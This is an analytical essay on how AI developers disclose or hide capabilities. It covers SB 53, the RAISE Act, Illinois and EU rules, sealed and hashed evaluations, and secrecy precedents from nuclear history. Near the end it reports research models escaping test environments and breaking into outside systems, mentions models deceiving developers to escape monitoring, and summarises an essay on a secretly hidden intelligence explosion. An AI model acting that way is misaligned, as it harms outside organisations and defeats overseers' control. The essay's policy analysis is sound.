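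Commercial habits often work against these controls. In October 2026 Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon and its leading score on a set of benchmarks before outsiders could use the model, as Mowshowitz complained. The same month Moonshot explained that the cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro were "by design, below what our pipeline can produce". This explanation also confirmed that Moonshot could build the stronger capability it was withholding. A reviewer could have cut the quoted words without weakening the safety measure, but customers and regulators would then have known less about why the model was limited.

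### Making silence uninformative

Flerov learned something from the missing fission papers only because physicists had published regularly before. Similarly, a developer that usually answers questions about its research reveals something when it stops.

When asked whether a particular ship carries nuclear weapons, the United States Navy will neither confirm nor deny it. It gives the same answer for ships that carry none, so an enemy learns nothing from the answer.

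A small calculation shows why consistency matters. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 0.2 chance that a developer has reached some capability. The developer always declines to comment when it has, but when it has not, it usually says so and declines only a fifth of the time. After a refusal, the rival's estimate should be

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 0.56.

If the developer always declined to comment, the estimate would stay at 0.2. One honest denial of a false rumour can therefore do lasting damage by making every later refusal more suspicious.

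Conjecture came close to this practice. At a conference, its employees are allowed to say that the company has secret projects they don't discuss, even if they don't work on any. Other parts of its policy are less consistent. Staff should admit to keeping secrets if asked directly, but otherwise avoid implying that they have any. If they change the subject only when they have something to hide, an attentive listener will eventually notice.

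AI companies have to sell their models, so they can't refuse all comment on capabilities. They could instead publish at fixed intervals and in little detail. For example, a developer might report every quarter which of three broad bands its strongest internal model has reached in cyber tests. If a model improved sharply in January, rivals would learn in April only whether it had entered a higher band. Developers could also publish papers on a regular schedule, keeping enough routine work in reserve that a secret project doesn't cause a noticeable gap.

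Publishing coarse information on a fixed schedule suits research progress much better than it suits warnings about danger. OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" ratings are already coarse, but the timing of its August warning about GPT-6 Astra revealed that it had found something to warn about. A fixed schedule would have hidden this but delayed the warning, which seems not worth it when people outside the company need to act on it. Some laws also set their own deadlines for developers to report certain facts.

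### Aschenbrenner's case for stricter secrecy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that American AI companies were giving their most important secrets to China. He thought algorithmic secrets needed state-level protection years before model weights did, because companies were already developing the methods that later, far more powerful systems would depend on. He wrote that thousands of people had access to these secrets, with almost no background checks or internal barriers, and that anyone could learn a good deal about them at a San Francisco party.

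He did not think secrecy was hopeless. Many people may need the basic idea behind a breakthrough, but probably only dozens need the details, and a company could vet those people, separate them from other staff and monitor them closely. For the strongest protection, he wanted researchers to work in secure government-style facilities, with security clearances and less freedom to leave. He pointed out that trading firms keep their secrets even though an employee could destroy a firm's advantage in an hour's conversation with a competitor.

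That comparison is his best evidence that the monthly risk per person can be very low. However, secrecy is easier for trading firms, which can make money from a method for years without anyone outside hearing of it. An AI company sells what its methods produce, so every customer can see that the methods work.

Aschenbrenner estimated that secrets could be worth as much to China as a tenfold or greater increase in computing power. According to RAND, algorithms have been improving by about a factor of three a year, so a tenfold advantage requires a lead of about two years. If thirty people know a secret and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing it in any month, the chance that it stays secret that long is slightly less than half. The vetting and monitoring he proposes would have to make that monthly chance considerably lower.

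Aschenbrenner also cites the physicist Enrico Fermi, who found in 1940 that graphite could work in a reactor and reluctantly agreed not to publish. A German physicist then made a faulty measurement and concluded that graphite was unsuitable. With no published figure to correct him, the German project chose heavy water, which Aschenbrenner calls a decisive mistake. The example supports hiding methods, since Fermi withheld a measurement. The wider silence on fission kept such results from Germany, but it also alerted Flerov.

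Events since 2024 count partly against him. He predicted that China would obtain the key breakthroughs within one to two years, and named reinforcement learning as one possible source of them. Three months later, OpenAI announced that reinforcement learning had made o1 much better at reasoning. Separating OpenAI's engineers more strictly could not have kept that research direction secret, because OpenAI chose to publicize it. The break-ins of 2026 support his argument better, because outsiders could still reach the companies' internal messages and code through ordinary business software.

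Aschenbrenner answered the objection that security slows research by arguing that a country is better off keeping its secrets and working at 90 per cent speed than working at full speed and having everything stolen. He thought all the companies should accept the slowdown together, because each hesitates to accept it alone. A developer working at 90 per cent speed loses 1.2 months of progress a year, which is worthwhile if secrecy denies its rivals more than that, as seems quite possible. But the 10 per cent slowdown is only his illustration, and nobody has measured the real figure for an AI company.

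Strict secrecy would not necessarily prevent every theft either. The Manhattan Project had guarded sites and strict internal barriers, but spies inside it still passed on about 10,000 pages.

The effect on safety work is harder to judge. Aschenbrenner believed secrecy would help, because a lead of a year or two, unlike one of a month or two, leaves time for caution. But safety researchers often have to combine facts from several projects. To judge whether a model is hiding its reasoning, for example, they may need to know how the company trained it, how it scored on tests and which problems other teams noticed. RAND's level 5 would bar people from belonging to more than one of the most secret projects, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues admit that this is particularly difficult in AI research. Outside researchers, who might spot faults that a company's own staff have missed, would see even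 less.

A developer can let safety staff cross the barriers if it accepts a higher risk of leaks. Telling 20 safety researchers a secret that 30 people already know would lower its chance of staying secret for a year from 70 to 55 per cent, at the leak rate assumed earlier. That extra risk seems worth accepting for a model that might be dangerous.

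## What developers must disclose, and to whom

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something seriously harmful, such as carrying out a cyberattack. If it can, those who might be harmed, such as hospitals, have a strong claim to be told. But rival developers read the same announcements, and the details that make a warning convincing also make it useful to them. For years developers decided for themselves what to disclose, through internal review, but laws in California and elsewhere now require some disclosures.

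### Two arguments for reporting less

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) argued that developers should test their models for dangerous capabilities and report the results, but it also explained how reporting could do harm. Its 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which are among the companies that would have to report.

One of their arguments concerns weapons. A test may show that a model can do something harmful that nobody knew a machine could do. A government that reads the result may then put money into a new weapon, hacking or tools for controlling its own citizens. Developers and auditors should therefore be careful about sharing such results. The supporting analogy is the atomic bomb, whose most valuable secret in the 1940s was supposedly that it was possible, as Wiener also claimed.

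The first premise is sometimes true, since few people had expected a model to finish AISI's simulated network attack as early as Mythos Preview did. Whether the second is true depends on what the reader already believed, and the bomb is a weaker analogy than it seems. Hiroshima probably influenced Stalin more by showing how valuable a bomb was than by proving that one would work. This partly helps the argument, because a test result can also raise the value a government places on a capability. For example, an official who already believed that AI could attack networks may still be struck by how cheaply it does so.

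The other argument is that publishing results may lead competitors to put less effort into safety. A model's scores on dangerous tasks usually rise with its general ability, so a rival that sees them before release may learn that a better product is coming and rush out its own, with less time for safety work. Or it may learn that it is falling behind and cut corners to catch up. For the second possibility, Shevlane and colleagues cite the game-theoretic study of AI races described earlier. The study supports them only in part, because it locates the danger in races that developers know to be close. Publishing results could therefore make a race less dangerous when one developer is clearly ahead.

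The same paper recommends "educational demonstrations", such as videos or interactive displays that show policymakers and the public what worrying models can do. These would be very persuasive evidence that a capability is possible, as the GPT-3 demonstrations were. Developers following the paper's advice would have to decide case by case whether it is better to demonstrate a capability or keep it secret.

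Shevlane and colleagues sketch a compromise for reports between developers. Developers would promptly tell each other about alignment problems, meaning signs that a model does not behave as its developer intended, but would describe its training only in outline. They would report a dangerous capability only once it had passed a threshold, and would wait until deployment to share more. Shevlane and colleagues suggest setting the thresholds high so that reports reveal little detail. OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical level of cyber risk took much the same form, although it was made to the public rather than only to other developers.

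A high threshold hides ordinary progress well but hides a breakthrough much less well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival gives a competitor's next model a 0.5 chance of passing a low threshold and a 0.05 chance of passing a high one. Learning that the model passed the low threshold gives the rival 1 bit of information, and learning that it passed the high one gives log2(1/0.05), or about 4.3 bits. On average, the high threshold reveals only 0.29 bits, against 1 bit for the low one, because the model nearly always fails the high threshold, as the rival expects. The compromise therefore deals better with the worry about competitors than with the worry about new weapons, where the most surprising results are the ones that most need protection.

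### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, over 300 times as many as GPT-3. Its heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they test for and reduce "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. When they deploy a new model, they must also publish summaries of their assessments of this risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

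Letting another organisation use a model counts as deployment, even if the model never goes on general sale, unless the access is mainly for testing. Anthropic therefore probably had to publish something about Mythos Preview, because its partners were using the model for real defensive work. But the law requires only summaries about catastrophic risk, so Anthropic did not have to disclose the details most useful to rival developers, which were the model's size, its price and the research advance that had improved it.

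A developer may cut whatever is "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must keep the full text for five years and describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as those reasons for secrecy allow.

Critics attacked this kind of clause for opposite reasons. Two weeks before the governor signed SB 53, Hattingh (2025) warned in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* that developers might escape accountability by invoking trade secrets. CCIA, a technology industry lobby group, wrote about New York's bill that developers shouldn't have to justify their redactions, and it preferred a law that never required them to disclose confidential information.

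Hattingh's worry seems more serious, because almost any unpublished test result could help a competitor and so might count as a trade secret. Only the state's Attorney General can sue over an unjustified redaction, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to it. But even a justified redaction can inform rivals. If a developer blacks out half a page of cyber results and cites national security, rivals learn roughly what Flerov learned from the missing papers on fission. A developer could avoid this by cutting the same kinds of detail from every report, including those on unremarkable models.

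SB 53 also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company can still refuse to confirm or deny a capability, but it would take a legal risk by falsely denying one.

### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York's RAISE Act gives developers much the same freedom. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, explains that they may redact their reports to protect "trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, or national security", or to comply with other laws, if they justify the cuts and keep records. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that large developers may also make limited redactions to the framework they publish every year.

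Illinois signed SB 315 into law on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that it closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the other two laws. The main addition is a compulsory audit by an independent third party, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls the first such requirement in the country. Unlike a redacted report, an audit could allow someone with access to the evidence to vouch for a conclusion without publishing that evidence.

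As of December 2026, only the Californian law is in force. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026) and the Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027. The future of all three laws is uncertain because the federal government has objected to state regulation of AI. In August, KPMG thought it unclear whether the federal government would challenge them. In November, Moses (2026) wrote in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that a Justice Department task force was targeting California's AI laws.

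The European Union relies more on private reporting. Developers can sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI models to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with the most powerful models send a detailed risk report to the European Commission's AI Office before putting a model on the market. They publish a summary only where the public needs one to assess or reduce the risks, and they may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the core priorities shared by the American state laws and international approaches as an emerging consensus. But these laws and approaches differ in how much of the evidence goes to the public and how much goes only to officials.

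### Telling officials and nobody else

SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Only officials who need the information may see it, and the public cannot obtain it through the state's public-records law. This rule would cover the stronger unreleased models that employees described to Axios in November if those models are large enough and their developers have assessed them.

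The state may pass reports about safety incidents on to legislators, the governor, the federal government and other agencies, but it must first "strongly" consider the risks to trade secrets and national security. From 2027 the office must also publish an annual report on incidents with the companies' names removed. Few companies train models on this scale, so an informed rival may be able to guess which one had the incident.

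Officials can also reveal a secret by acting on it. If an agency learns privately that a model can break into hospital networks and then tells every hospital to install updates by Friday, other developers will guess why. An agency can partly hide its reason by giving general advice, as AISI did in April, but this becomes harder as the danger becomes more urgent.

The law protects some employees who report dangers, mainly those who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. They may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. These provisions don't protect employees who speak to journalists, although other laws may. Protecting only these reports is a sensible way to limit what rivals learn, but it works only if officials act on the reports they receive.

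### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed in the company's *We Must Pace the Frontier* to embedding third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment. An evaluator working inside a developer can watch a model during training and ask why a test came out as it did, but the public then hears only the conclusion.

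California may make such arrangements compulsory. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September. One creates a voluntary licence for auditors, and the other requires everyone who conducts certain AI audits to register from 2029. Neither law requires developers to be audited, but nine days after signing them Newsom ordered officials to consider placing licensed auditors at frontier companies.

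An embedded evaluator learns the direction of the research as well as the results, and might reveal either, including after changing jobs. California's new rules address part of this problem. Auditors may not have a financial or other interest that would impair their judgement, and they may not assign people to audit work they were responsible for at the company within the previous 12 months. But the rules also require auditors to keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, which creates a second archive that someone could steal from.

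### Hiding the test from the developer and the model from the tester

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. A developer that obtains the questions can train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the test then measures memory. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports an experiment that protected both the questions and the model's weights. The evaluation group AVERI wanted to run unused safety questions on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. Google and AVERI first approved the software that would run the test, and the hardware let them verify that it was running that software. The encrypted questions and weights then went into a sealed computing environment at Google, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

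This keeps the method secret on both sides, but it still produces a score. Once somebody publishes that a model passed a difficult test, rivals learn what is possible, however well the computers protected everything else.

Hashed benchmarks are meant to let anyone run a test without circulating the dangerous answers. Suppose experts write questions whose answers would help somebody build a weapon. They compute a hash of each answer, a short code like those Anthropic published for unfixed software flaws. They include the question in the calculation so that an attacker has to work on each code separately. An organiser sends the questions to the other experts, who hash their own answers, and keeps only the questions for which enough of the codes match. The public gets the questions and the codes. A developer hashes its model's answer to each question and checks it against the published code.

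The answers have to be short and unambiguous, because changing one letter changes the whole code. They also have to be hard to guess, since anyone can crack a yes-or-no question by hashing both answers. The experts can slow down guessing by choosing a calculation that takes one processor core about a minute. Trying 100,000 possible answers would then take one core about 69 days, but somebody who rents 1,000 cores would need less than two hours.

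Even if nobody cracks the codes by guessing, this benchmark has its own small confirmation effect. If an unreliable model gives someone ten plausible answers, they can use a match to identify the right one. The questions also show which problems experts consider important, so they are an attention hazard for readers who can't answer them. A developer can also misreport its results, since nobody else needs to see the model's answers.

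Delaying publication is simpler, and SB 53 in effect permits it because the public report is due only when the developer deploys the model. The table compares the main ways of informing some readers before others.

| Arrangement | Who learns the result first | What it protects | What still leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential report to a government or safety institute | a small number of officials or testers | the result and the evidence | copies sent to other agencies; visible action in response |
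| Embedded evaluator | the evaluator | the details behind a public conclusion | what the evaluator remembers; the evaluator's files |
| Test in a sealed environment | the evaluator, then the developer | the weights and the questions | the score, once published |
| Publication after a delay | staff and partners | the result, until the chosen date | rumours; the partners' preparations |
| Hashed answers | the developer that runs the test | the correct answers | the questions; confirmation of a good guess |

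If a warning requires somebody to act and a few organisations can fix the problem, a confidential report seems the best of these options. It is a poor choice when thousands of organisations need to hear the warning, as with the one about Mythos Preview.

### "Born secret"

Governments have also tried to make certain facts secret by law, no matter who discovers them. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, explain that under the American Atomic Energy Act of 1954, some information about nuclear weapons is classified from the moment anyone creates it, even someone outside government who has never seen a classified document. The Attorney General can ask a court to stop anyone about to reveal it.

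In 1979 the government used the Act against the magazine *The Progressive*. The writer Howard Morland had interviewed scientists and officials and written an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government conceded that the underlying science was public but argued that the danger came from ideas "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". The judge in *United States v. Progressive* had some apprehension but granted a preliminary injunction against publication.

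The secret lasted about six more months. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by another amateur researcher that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article. By then, interested readers could tell from the lawsuit that Morland was on the right track. The public had known since the 1950s that hydrogen bombs existed. The government was trying to protect the direction and method, but it could not sue without confirming that they were worth protecting.

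John Aristotle Phillips, a physics student at Princeton, had already made a similar point about atomic bombs. In 1976 he designed one on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work. Phillips said he wanted to show that the country needed stronger safeguards on plutonium. Such safeguards were a better remedy than secrecy, because plutonium is easier to guard than knowledge of how to build a bomb.

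Zhang and Henderson think the Act could apply to AI. If a model combined public facts into instructions for a bomb, its answer might be classified even though no person had written it. The developer of a closed model could filter such answers, but the weights of an open-weight model might themselves count as secret, and nobody can recall them after release. SB 53 partly avoids the issue by excluding information that is publicly available "in a substantially similar form". But Morland's article shows how hard that test can be to apply, because each fact may be public while the combination is new.

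The authors doubt that restricting information is the right approach if ordinary people gain access to models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets. They suggest concentrating on later steps in building a weapon. This approach works less well for cyberattacks, because a competent attacker needs little besides a computer. The Act would not help with cyberattacks, since it covers only nuclear information.

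### The laser enrichment licence

In November 2010 the American Physical Society petitioned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to require anyone seeking a licence to enrich or reprocess nuclear material to assess the risk of nuclear proliferation. A company owned mainly by General Electric and Hitachi had applied for a licence to enrich uranium with lasers in North Carolina. Several countries had experimented with laser enrichment for decades without making it a commercial success. Critics feared that such plants would be small and hard to detect, and that a profitable one would show that the method could succeed commercially and encourage other governments to try again.

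The commission granted the licence in September 2012 and rejected the petition the following year, saying in essence that its existing rules were enough. Those rules protect classified drawings, equipment and nuclear material. They are good at keeping the method secret, but no security rule can hide that a licensed plant is making money. The commission therefore left the physicists' question largely unanswered, and it was never settled in practice because the company didn't build the plant.

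The licensing decision was a good time to ask the question because the plant had not been built and the commission could still have refused. AI regulators usually get involved later. SB 53 requires a developer to assess what its model might do, but not whether announcing the model would help someone else build one. By the time the public report is due, the developer has trained the model and is about to release it to customers, whose use will show others that it works.

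### The case for outside scrutiny

All these arrangements depend on somebody outside the company finding out enough. In the *Science* article *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz argues that the most important findings about frontier AI are also the hardest to verify. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently disclosed that research models had got out of their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies with admitting this, but points out that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or checked what happened.

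California's reporting rules might not have helped. Most of SB 53's definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Developers would probably not have to report a break-in that hurt nobody unless it involved that kind of deception.

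AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is still the right place to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the same problem as an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may lock in bad rules if they act early or leave the public exposed if they wait. It argues that SB 53 eases the dilemma by making companies produce evidence that officials can check. Since working on the report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another writer has joined the California office that receives the companies' reports. They are well placed to know what each side needs, but their moves also show how small the pool of independent experts is.

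Critics want independent evaluation and enforceable standards as well as evidence. Moses complains that developers write most of the current disclosures themselves, and wants the law to require them to accept more independent evaluators. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) make the same demand in their title, *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) proposes giving federal agencies the power to set and enforce safety standards for companies.

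Independent checks can strengthen the signal that a capability is feasible, as AISI's did for Mythos Preview. Supporters of checking rarely discuss this drawback, which applies equally to the most alarming results. But checking also stops false signals, which can do damage, as the stolen plans behind the Soviet Tube did. An evaluator who reports only to officials avoids most of the drawback, but then the public has to trust the officials.

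The most serious worry about secrecy is that a company could hide an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve so quickly that they soon surpass people in every field that matters. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that the company might keep quiet to stop competitors from racing harder, to keep foreign spies away, or because it feared that its own government would shut it down or take it over. It might also care less about selling its best model, since the model would be more useful doing research. The author thinks such a secret is somewhat unlikely but plausible.

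If AI systems did most of the work, perhaps only 30 people would understand what was happening. At the leak rate assumed in the previous section, they would probably keep the secret for six months, despite the usual objection that too many people would know. The essay points out that a company can monitor AI workers completely, erase their memories and keep them from leaving the building. It could also use them to watch the remaining human staff.

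There are good objections, some of which the author raises. Huge data centres are visible from space, investors pay more readily for products they can see, and foreign intelligence services might find out anyway. The author answers that the data centres would already exist, and that a building full of AI researchers looks from outside like one serving customers.

The essay also says a whistleblower probably wouldn't be believed, because people have heard so many exaggerated claims about AI. Commenters thought model logs or internal papers could be persuasive. Congress reacted to the Axios report even though the employees had supplied no test scores, which gives some reason for optimism.

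SB 53's requirement that developers report privately on internal models is the existing rule best suited to this danger, because it applies whether or not a model is released. However, the company runs the tests, writes the summary and can propose its own schedule. If AI research speeds up enough, three months between reports may be too long. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November California recommended new legislation that would include safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and emergency powers. Ordinary Californian bills take effect the following January, so without special procedures such a law would be unlikely to apply before 2028.
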